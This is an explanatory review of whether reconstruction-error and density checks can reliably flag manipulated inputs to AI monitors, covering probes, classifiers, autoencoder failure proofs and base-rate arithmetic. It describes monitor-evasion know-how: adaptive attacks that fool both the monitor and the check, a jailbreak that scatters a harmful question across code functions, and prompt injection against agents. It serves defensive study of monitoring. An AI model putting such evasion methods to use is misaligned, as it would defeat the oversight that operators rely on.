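# Can reconstruction checks reliably flag manipulated inputs to AI monitors?

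## What a reconstruction check is and what a monitor needs from it

A reconstruction check tests for inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system normally receives. It passes an input, such as a photograph, through a generative model that compresses and then rebuilds it, and measures the difference between the copy and the original, called the reconstruction error. A large error counts as a sign that something is wrong with the input, possibly that someone altered it on purpose. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists reconstruction error as one of four families of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

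Such a check could in principle protect a *monitor*, which is a classifier or model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and flags what looks harmful. Developers cannot read everything a chatbot or software agent does, so they rely on monitors for much of this work. *Loss of Oversight*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), argues that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people being able to audit, monitor and investigate these systems. An attacker who can alter what a monitor reads may be able to change whether it flags something, so a test that exposed altered inputs would be very useful.

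### What monitors read and who can alter it

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three design choices: which part of the record it reads, how often it reads, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold the operator picked.

Monitors read different kinds of material. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's production safeguard for its Claude models, which follows whole exchanges, prompt and reply together, while the model is still writing. Its first stage is a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations rather than text. Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes each word. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and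 colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed probes against prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation because the language model has to compute its activations anyway.

Agents give monitors more input to check because they call tools such as mail clients and web browsers. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), one classifier examines each action before it runs, and probes scan the tools' output for planted instructions. Some agents operate a browser through screenshots, so part of their input is images. In older safety-critical systems, the input comes from cameras. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) discusses runtime monitors for self-driving cars, surgical robots and landing drones, which are meant to reject a neural network's prediction when it is likely to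 be wrong.

People manipulate these inputs either to evade detection or to cause false alarms. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes both aims for security software in general. Most attackers want the monitor to pass something harmful as harmless. Others want a stream of false alarms, which slows the system down or triggers a damaging response, such as the deletion of legitimate files.

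Pramod and colleagues distinguish attacks by a user, who splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, from attacks by an outsider, who hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read (prompt injection). This difference affects where a reconstruction check would have to be placed. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested one monitor that reads only the names and arguments of an agent's tool calls, never the injected text. A reconstruction check on that monitor's input would examine what the hijacked agent wrote but not what the attacker wrote.

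### Encoding, decoding and the threshold

Meng and Chen (2017) introduced the first well-known version of the check in *MagNet*, to protect image classifiers. An *encoder* e turns the input x into a code e(x). In the classic design, the code holds far fewer numbers than the input, so the encoder has to discard detail. A *decoder* d then turns the code into a copy the same size as the input. Together they form an *autoencoder*, ae(x) = d(e(x)). An engineer trains both parts on normal examples only, adjusting them until originals and copies differ little on average. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't need attacks for training. Meng and Chen point out that a detector trained on known attacks tends to miss attacks generated in another way.

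The next ingredient is a distance. For images the simplest choice compares pixels:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

With the exponent p = 1, the formula adds up the differences over all pixels. Larger values of p give more weight to the pixel that differs most. Meng and Chen used both p = 1 and p = 2. A check can also compare the features a neural network extracts from the original and the copy, a classifier's outputs for each, or, for text, their meaning.

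Finally, the check needs a threshold t, and it flags the input when E(x) exceeds t. To set t, the engineer runs the autoencoder on normal examples that it did not see in training, decides what share of them the check may wrongly flag, and picks the lowest t that stays within that share. With 10,000 examples and a limit of 0.1%, ten normal examples will have errors above t. A count that small has a large sampling error, so the true share of normal inputs wrongly flagged could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Strict limits therefore need many normal examples, and they also need normal data to stay the same after the engineer sets t.

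A *diffusion model*, which is trained to remove noise from images step by step, can replace the autoencoder. The check adds noise to the input, which erases fine detail, and the model then restores a plausible image from what is left. Adding more noise erases more of any manipulation but also more of the legitimate content. Diffusion models are also used for *purification*, a related defence in which the system gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original. Purification succeeds if the classifier classifies the reconstruction correctly, and it does not flag manipulated inputs.

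### Why a poor copy might point to tampering

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like static. Pictures of recognisable things occupy a tiny region, called the *data manifold*, of the space of all possible images. An autoencoder trained on normal pictures is trained to rebuild only pictures from this region. If an attacker's changes push a picture out of the region, the autoencoder should return a picture inside or near it, and the distance between the input and the output is the reconstruction error.

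As a simplified case, suppose the normal data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, and the autoencoder projects every input onto that subspace. Normal inputs then come back unchanged. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to a normal input, the reconstruction error equals the length of the part of δ perpendicular to the subspace. The part along the subspace adds nothing to the error, however large it is. With n = 3,072 and k = 100, a random perturbation has on average about 97% of its squared length perpendicular to the subspace, so random noise shows up clearly. But attackers don't choose perturbations at random, and one who finds a δ that lies entirely within the subspace and still changes the monitor's verdict will get past this check with an error of zero.

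So the argument requires manipulated inputs to lie off the manifold, which Meng and Chen offer as a conjecture that other researchers share. They also build this assumption into their definition of an adversarial example, which is an input that the classifier gets wrong and that does not occur naturally. They treat natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong as ordinary test errors, which an attacker would find laborious to collect. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, instead define an adversarial example as an input that is close to a natural one but receives a different label, so whether it lies on or off the manifold must be tested by experiment. After attacking ten detection methods of several kinds, they concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

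Meng and Chen's exclusion seems to leave out important attacks on monitors that read text. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the words of a harmful question across a series of small functions in a codebase and asked the model to put them back together. Each function is unremarkable code, so it is hard to say how the input falls outside the region of normal code. The attackers also didn't have to collect natural mistakes by brute force to produce it.

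The argument also depends on the model copying inputs outside the manifold badly. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the objective penalises bad copies of normal data but doesn't reward bad copies of anything else.

### Unusual, tampered with, or misjudged

An input can be unusual, it can have been tampered with, and the monitor's verdict on it can be wrong. These are separate properties, though writers on detection often confuse them. A photograph of a street in heavy snow may be unlike anything in the training data even though nobody has altered it, and the classifier may still label it correctly. If an attacker swaps one word in a prompt for a synonym, the prompt has been manipulated but looks like any other. Monitors also make mistakes on ordinary inputs that no one has altered.

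Guérin and colleagues tested how well rejecting unusual inputs catches the inputs a classifier gets wrong. They first showed that "unusual" is vague. As they raised the brightness of a standard set of small test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and no step marks the point where the images become *out-of-distribution*, that is, unlike the training data. To avoid having to draw that line, they simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every image from a foreign set and accepts every image from the familiar one, and ran it on 27 foreign sets and two neural networks. When the foreign images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught a median of under 93% of the network's errors. When the foreign images were familiar ones with altered brightness, blur or adversarial perturbations, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many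 correct predictions.

Because of how the experiment was designed, every missed error was a mistake on a familiar image. These mistakes matter even to a defender who cares only about attackers, because an attacker can search for them and no improvement in detecting unusual images will reveal them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a related criticism of methods that judge unfamiliarity by a classifier's own features or confidence. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard score, based on how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, barely separated the dogs from the familiar classes, because training had never required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. A reconstruction check avoids this fault by using a generative model.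 But it has the same general limitation, because its score measures only how badly one model, trained on one body of data, rebuilds an input. Further evidence is needed to conclude that someone tampered with the input or that the monitor is wrong about it.

### What the attacker knows

An *oblivious* attacker does not know that the check exists and attacks only the monitor. A *grey-box* attacker knows the kind of check and how its owners trained it, but does not have the trained parameters. Such an attacker can train a similar check and rely on *transferability*, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another. A *white-box* attacker knows everything, including the parameters. Carlini and Wagner call nearly the same three categories zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. Meng and Chen use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the protected classifier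 completely but lacks the defence's parameters, whereas Pauling and colleagues use it for one who can only query a model and observe its predictions.

Carlini and Wagner note that results against one type of attacker can carry over to others. If an oblivious attacker can beat a check, better-informed attackers can too, since they can use the same attack. A check that withstands every white-box attack also withstands grey-box ones. But a check that withstands an oblivious attacker may still fail against better-informed ones.

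An *adaptive attack* is one designed against the whole defended system. Starting from an input x that the monitor would flag, the attacker searches for an altered version x′ that meets three conditions at once:

- the monitor judges x′ harmless;
- E(x′) ≤ t, so the reconstruction check stays silent;
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays small.

An oblivious attacker ignores the middle condition. The number ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change that an experiment allows. Experimenters often apply it to each pixel separately. A budget of 8/255, for instance, lets the attacker change every colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Other budgets limit the number of altered pixels or the overall length of the change. Budgets make experiments comparable, but few real attackers have to stay within one. For example, someone who plants instructions in a web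 page for an agent to find can write as much as the page will hold.

### Counting alarms

The *detection rate* is the share of manipulated inputs that a check flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. Some papers instead report a miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, reports it alongside a false alarm rate. Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false positive rate. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it, the *AUROC*, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The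 AUROC for the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment was 0.537.

Researchers like the AUROC because it requires no choice of threshold, but operators have to choose one, usually where false positives are rare. False positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the graph's width, so a check that detected nothing in that range could still reach an AUROC of 0.999.

False positives matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000,000 inputs a day and attackers have manipulated 100 of them. A check with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 90 of the manipulated inputs and about 1,000 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

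| False positive rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The general formula, for a detection rate D, a false positive rate F and a share π of manipulated inputs, is

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where *precision* means the share of alarms that are real. Better detection hardly helps. If the check in the example caught all 100 manipulated inputs at the 0.1% rate, precision would rise only from 8% to 9%.

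Axelsson (1999) made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

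Recent measurements on AI agents are consistent with the arithmetic. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector of hijacked agents that reached a respectable AUROC of 0.879. If attackers had hijacked 2% of the sessions, a far higher share than in the example above, its precision would have been 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. The false positive rate also depended on the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, and changing only that proportion moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

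### What "reliably" has to mean

How many false positives an operator can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarm blocks a user or triggers human review, the limit is strict. Cunningham and colleagues report that their complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for the version that Sharma and colleagues (2025) presented in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and they treat the lower rate as part of what makes the system practical. If a reconstruction check with a false positive rate of 0.1% were added to that system and allowed to block inputs, the check alone would produce about twice as many flags as the existing system. An operator can tolerate many more false positives if an alarm only sends the input to a second, more careful classifier. The probe at the front of Cunningham and colleagues' system passes on about 5.5% of all traffic in this way.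 A check that raises too many false alarms to block inputs might still be useful as a filter, provided the next stage can tell which of the escalated inputs are manipulated.

The detection rate a monitor needs also depends on the circumstances, above all on whether the attacker can try again. If a check catches 90% of attempts and attempts are independent, an attacker with twenty tries has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. Suspending the account after the first alarm lowers that chance considerably.

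From here on, a check counts as reliable if it reaches a useful detection rate, at a false positive rate the operator can tolerate, against an attacker who knows the check is there. Experiments most often leave out the last condition. Of the eleven evaluations of agent-monitoring detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only one included attackers who adapt. But a deployed monitor faces people who try, watch what happens and try again. Cunningham and colleagues logged about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours when testing their final system. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

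## Autoencoders that reconstruct anomalies well

Training doesn't ensure that an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so only experiments can show whether it does. Most of these experiments come from anomaly detection, which looks for things like cracked bottles and tumours. These tests are easier than attacks on a monitor would be, because cracks and tumours aren't designed to get past the check.

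### Factories and hospitals

The standard test for industrial inspection is MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs in 15 categories, each showing one product or material, such as bottles or leather. Engineers train a detector on flawless examples, then test whether it can separate damaged examples from flawless ones. For five of the materials, *Noise & pattern* (2025) reports AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.95 for an older autoencoder and 1.00 on all five for a new one. Over all 15 categories, *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.990, and *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 0.987. The network in the latter paper reconstructs features instead of pixels, and the paper credits its success at detecting missing parts to a training task that simple copying cannot solve. Some categories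 remain harder than others. The autoencoder in *RcAE* (2025) separates damaged bottles from flawless ones perfectly but has an AUROC of 0.944 on capsules.

Much of this success probably comes from how uniform the photographs are. *SuperAD* (2025) describes a successor dataset, MVTec AD 2, which adds transparent and reflective objects and varied lighting. Two leading detectors, which do not rely purely on reconstruction, score only 0.587 and 0.538 on it. The score measures how completely a detector marks defective areas while wrongly marking at most 5% of normal pixels, so it is stricter than AUROC and not comparable with it. But another detector's score fell by 51.1% when only the lighting changed.

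Results on medical images vary even more. In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a plain autoencoder on healthy images only. It reached an AUROC of 0.995 on endoscopy images, 0.675 on a set of chest X-rays and 0.368 on tissue slides, where the diseased samples usually had a smaller error than the healthy ones. When the researchers measured the error in a pretrained network's features instead of in pixels, the AUROC rose to 0.761 on tissue slides but fell from 0.745 to 0.684 on skin images. On a set of brain scans, they also tried treating the brightest pixels as tumour, without any reconstruction. This rule matched the true tumours better than every method they tested on this task except one, an autoencoder trained to remove noise.

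Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six methods on about 3,000 brain scans of healthy people and tested them on strokes, tumours and other lesions. Reconstruction methods marked the lesions best, but overlap with the true lesions ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65 across methods and lesion types, where 1 is perfect. The methods most often missed small or faint lesions. False positives were also hard to control. With one threshold per method fixed in advance, the share of healthy tissue wrongly marked differed between groups of scans and rose with people's age. More data would probably not help much, since most methods did almost as well with 3% of the training scans.

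An AI monitor's inputs vary far more than photographs of bottles do, so the medical results are probably the better guide to how reconstruction checks would perform on them.

### Zero error far from all the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that some autoencoders copy certain inputs perfectly no matter how far those inputs lie from the training data. They begin with principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest method that compresses data and rebuilds it. PCA finds the k directions along which the training data vary most. Let V be the matrix whose k columns are these directions. The columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. With inputs written as rows, the encoder computes xV, which is a code of k numbers, and the decoder multiplies the code by Vᵀ. The whole autoencoder is

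ae(x) = xVVᵀ

Now take any code c and decode it into an input a = cVᵀ. Passing a through the autoencoder gives

ae(a) = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The copy equals the input, so the error is zero. This holds for every c, including codes unlike any that the training data produce.

It remains to show that a can be far from all the data. Let pᵢ be the copy of the training example xᵢ, which is its projection onto the flat subspace that the columns of V span. The difference between xᵢ and pᵢ is perpendicular to the subspace, and the difference between pᵢ and a lies within it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

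‖xᵢ − a‖² = ‖xᵢ − pᵢ‖² + ‖pᵢ − a‖²

so a is at least as far from the training example as from its projection. The projections of a finite training set fill only a bounded part of the subspace, which itself has no end. Bouman and Heskes start at the outer edge of this part and move outward along the subspace until a is farther than any chosen distance from every example. The error stays at zero throughout. Real training examples rarely lie exactly in the subspace and so have errors above zero, which means that the check rates the distant point as more normal than they are.

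The proof also applies to linear autoencoders, which are neural networks whose layers only multiply and add. The layers of such a network reduce to one encoding matrix and one decoding matrix. After ideal training, the encoding matrix is VC for some invertible matrix C, and the decoding matrix is C⁻¹Vᵀ. Their product is again VVᵀ, so the network reconstructs inputs exactly as PCA does. Adding constant terms to the layers only shifts the subspace so that it passes through the mean of the data.

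Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and most use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For these networks, Bouman and Heskes give an example rather than a general proof. If all normal data lie on a diagonal line, a small ReLU network can copy them perfectly with the same weights as a linear one, as long as the number entering the ReLU is positive for every normal input. That number stays positive for points much farther out along the line, so the network copies those points perfectly too.

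### The diagonal by hand

Suppose the normal data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the autoencoder projects every point onto the diagonal. Its encoder averages the two coordinates to get a code y, and its decoder returns the point (y, y). The mean squared error works out as

E(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² / 4

| Input | Code | Copy | Mean squared error | Distance to the nearest normal point |
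|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 | 140 |
| (100, 101) | 100.5 | (100.5, 100.5) | 0.25 | 141 |

The point (100, 100) has zero error although it is far from all the data, while (1, 0), which is close to them, has an error of 0.25. The error depends only on the difference between the coordinates, so it measures the distance to the whole infinite line, not to the stretch where the data are. With a threshold of 0.01, the check accepts every point whose coordinates differ by at most 0.2, which is an infinite strip around the line.

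Applying a ReLU to the code closes one end of the strip. The input (−100, −100) has the code −100, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the copy is (0, 0) and the error is 10,000. The other end stays open, so (100, 100) still passes.

### Extrapolation beyond the data

To test whether trained networks behave like this, Bouman and Heskes trained a small autoencoder with a one-number code on 100 points from a simple two-dimensional distribution, then mapped its reconstruction error across the plane. With ReLU units and a single cluster of points, the error fell below 0.1 in an area well outside the data, lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Data along a curve produced even larger low-error areas outside the data.

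They attribute this to the ReLU units, each of which is either on or off and stops switching beyond the edge of the data. The network then acts as a linear map, so the argument for linear autoencoders applies, though only approximately, because the encoder and decoder may not match exactly there. If they don't match, the error eventually grows with distance. Sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large inputs, did not extrapolate this way, but most engineers have stopped using them because they are hard to train in deep networks.

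The experiment on real images used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They then decoded a grid of possible codes into images and passed each image through the autoencoder. One code far from those of the training images produced an image that shared some features with the digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high, so any threshold that accepts even one training image also accepts this one. (The errors are presumably summed over all pixels, since pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot have a mean squared error above 1.)

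Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. Points in a plane, such as (100, 100), have no such limit. The MNIST result indicates that an autoencoder can still reconstruct anomalies well within the pixel limit. Some extrapolation is desirable, though. In a second network, trained on 0s and 1s, an area of low reconstruction error at the edge of the training data contained slanted 1s. These were rare in the data but valid digits, so a useful check should accept them.

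### Interpolation between clusters

Autoencoders can also reconstruct anomalies well when they lie in gaps between normal points. If the normal points in the diagonal example sat only near (0, 0) and (1, 1), the autoencoder would still copy (0.5, 0.5) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes found such gaps in their experiments with two clusters. Sigmoid units also failed here, because the units that reconstruct each cluster mix in the space between them. However, no point in that space had a lower error than every normal point. In the network for 0 and 1, a code between the two groups decoded into a blend of both digits, which had an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-copied training image.

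Bouman and Heskes searched for these pictures, so the low errors show that the regions exist but not how often an ordinary anomaly falls into one. Experiments with natural anomalies suggest that this can happen often. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and used the tenth as the anomaly. The AUROC averaged 0.677 but was only 0.131 when the missing digit was 1, so the autoencoder usually copied 1s better than the digits it had trained on. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network builds the missing digit from parts of the others. For instance, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

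Their autoencoder for small colour photographs of animals and vehicles did worse still. Its AUROC was 0.175 for pictures of house numbers and 0.006 for plain grey images, so nearly every grey image had a smaller reconstruction error than nearly every photograph. Simple images are easy to copy, even if the network has not trained on them. (Density models, which estimate how probable an image is, have a similar weakness.) The same autoencoder detected random noise perfectly, so detecting noise is weak evidence that an autoencoder will detect other anomalies.

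Detection seems to depend heavily on how varied the normal data is. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a plain autoencoder on one MNIST digit at a time, with the other nine as anomalies, and reached an average AUROC of 0.962. The comparison with Yoon and colleagues' 0.677 is rough because the networks differ, but an autoencoder that has learned nine digits has many more parts to combine. Even a single class can be too varied. Trained on colour photographs of one kind of object, Gong and colleagues' plain autoencoder reached only 0.571.

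Bouman and Heskes found the problem in only some networks, depending on the random starting weights and which digits they chose as normal. Some regions of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. This is more troubling for someone deploying a check than a consistent failure would be, because an autoencoder can do well on every anomaly its owner has collected and still miss a new one.

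### A narrower code

The simplest fix is to limit how much information the autoencoder's code can carry, so that it has less capacity to describe anomalies. A network with a very large code could learn to return every input unchanged, and would then detect nothing. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) prove that this cannot happen if the code has less than half as many numbers as the layers next to it. They also argue that the ideal code carries exactly as much information as the normal data contain, because a smaller code loses normal detail and a larger one has spare capacity for anomalies.

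Their experiments on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain scans fit this account. The table gives the AUROC for several code sizes.

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | Brain scans (BraTS2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
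| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Shrinking the code from 128 numbers to 4 makes detection much better on the X-rays but much worse on one set of brain scans. The researchers could identify the best size only because they had labelled anomalies to test on, and the main attraction of the method is that it shouldn't need them. An autoencoder with a very small code can also still reconstruct anomalies well. The one in the diagonal example has a code of one number, and Bouman and Heskes limited their MNIST codes to two numbers to rule out wholesale copying.

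### Memory modules

Gong and colleagues restrict what the decoder can receive. Their network stores a fixed number of typical codes learned from the normal data. The encoder computes a code for each input, and the network compares it with the stored codes and gives the most similar ones the largest weights. It sets very small weights to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and passes the weighted average of the stored codes to the decoder. An anomaly should therefore come out looking like normal data. For instance, a network trained only on 5s turned a 9 into a 5 of similar shape.

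In the diagonal example, this would stop the extrapolation, because if all stored codes lie between 0 and 1, every weighted average of them does too. The best copy of (100, 100) would be (1, 1), with an error of 9,801. But an average of two stored codes can still fall in the gap between two clusters, and the method discourages this interpolation only by keeping most weights at zero.

Adding the memory raised the average AUROC modestly, from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST, from 0.571 to 0.609 on colour photographs and from 0.917 to 0.941 on a set of surveillance videos. Bouman and Heskes object that the memory makes the network much worse at reconstruction and harder to train. In *MedIAnomaly*, adding a memory lowered the AUROC on one set of brain scans from 0.826 to 0.639. Cai, Zhang and colleagues found that the codes of healthy and diseased images were thoroughly mixed, so replacing a code with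 similar normal ones does little to separate the two groups.

### Distance in the code space

Another repair keeps the autoencoder and adds a second measurement. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, noticed that an autoencoder trained only on 0s reconstructed some other digits better than it reconstructed about half of the 0s in the test set. They reasoned that these other digits must have unusual codes, so their score adds the *Mahalanobis distance* to the reconstruction error. This distance measures how far an input's code is from the average training code, adjusted for how the codes normally vary.

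This easily catches (100, 100). If the normal points are spread evenly along the diagonal, their codes have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, so a code of 100 is more than 340 standard deviations from the mean. But the method can miss anomalies that fall between clusters. If the normal points form one cluster near (0, 0) and another near (1, 1), the average code is 0.5, so the point midway between them gets the best possible score on both measurements even though no normal points are near it.

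Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances between codes are dependable in general, since an anomaly's code can lie among those of normal inputs, particularly where two normal classes meet. Denouden and colleagues largely avoided this situation by using one digit at a time as normal data. The combined score improved the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, including from 0.778 to 0.836 for the digit 8, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5.

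### Normalized autoencoders

Yoon and colleagues changed the training itself, so that it penalises good copies of the wrong inputs. Their *normalized autoencoder* treats the reconstruction error as a statement about probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Ω

Here T is a constant that sets the scale, and Ω is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible inputs add up to one. Because the total is fixed, a low error in one region lowers the probability of all other inputs, including the training data. The autoencoder in the diagonal example could not satisfy this condition, because its strip of low error is infinitely long and Ω would be infinite.

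Nobody can compute Ω directly for images. Instead, during training, the method generates inputs that the current autoencoder copies well, then adjusts the network to raise their error while lowering the error on real data. The gains were far larger than those of the other repairs. The average AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.955 for detecting the missing MNIST digit, from 0.175 to 0.920 for house numbers among colour photographs, and from 0.006 to 0.963 for plain grey images.

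These results depend heavily on how the method searches for well-copied inputs. When two standard search procedures replaced the one Yoon and colleagues designed, the MNIST averages were 0.679 and 0.682, hardly better than with no repair. Training can remove a region of low error only if the search reaches it, and the search takes a lot of computation. Bouman and Heskes nevertheless single out this work as an example of constraining what an autoencoder copies outside the normal data, which they think ordinary training needs but lacks.

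They advise users to search any trained autoencoder for anomalies that it reconstructs with low error before relying on it. If the code has only two numbers, a grid search is enough. For larger codes they propose gradient descent, which changes an input step by step to lower the error. This can reveal a fault, but finding nothing does not prove that the autoencoder is sound. A white-box attacker can run the same search.

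## Density models that rate unfamiliar images as more probable

*Density models* estimate probability density directly, whereas normalized autoencoders derive it from reconstruction error. Training raises the *likelihood* of normal examples, which is the probability density the model assigns to them. Because total probability is fixed, as it is in normalized autoencoders, this should lower the density elsewhere. A check could then flag every input whose likelihood falls below a threshold, an idea that goes back at least to Christopher Bishop's work in 1994.

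### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this check can fail on ordinary images. They trained density models on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on SVHN, which contains images of house numbers from Google Street View. The models gave the SVHN images higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images, including those they had trained on.

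Their main model was Glow, a *normalizing flow*. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a code z with as many numbers as the image. Training shapes f so that the codes resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, in which all numbers are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The likelihood of an image is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. The table gives results in *bits per dimension*, roughly the number of bits that a compression program built on the model would need per colour value. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

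| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | the training photographs | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | new CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | images of a single colour | 0.589 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | new Fashion-MNIST images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

Two other kinds of density model also rated unfamiliar images as more probable. So did Glow when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and tested it on house numbers. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and at no point during training did Glow rate the familiar images as more probable. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give photographs a higher likelihood.

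In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested a different flow, which was trained on CIFAR-10 and had an AUROC of 0.026 for detecting house numbers. Treating high likelihoods as suspicious would raise this to 0.974, but would lower the AUROC of a flow trained on house numbers and tested on photographs from 0.997 to 0.003. An operator who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't tell which rule to use.

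Newer models still have this problem. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and found that it rated images of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. The reversal is rare in tabular data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) investigates this difference.

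### Density and volume

A high density at a point does not mean that samples often fall near it. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the log density is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, but its samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away, because a sample's squared length is the sum of 3,072 squared numbers that average 1 each. The log density at the origin is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than the average sample's, while the samples' log densities have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. A check that flags low densities would therefore rate the origin as the most normal point, although the Gaussian practically never produces anything near it.

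The reason is that between 50 and 55 units from the origin, the volume of a thin shell grows faster than the density falls. The density falls by a factor of about e²⁶², while the shell's volume, which is proportional to the distance raised to the power 3,071, grows by a factor of about e²⁹³. The shell at 55 units therefore holds roughly ten trillion times as much probability as the shell at 50.

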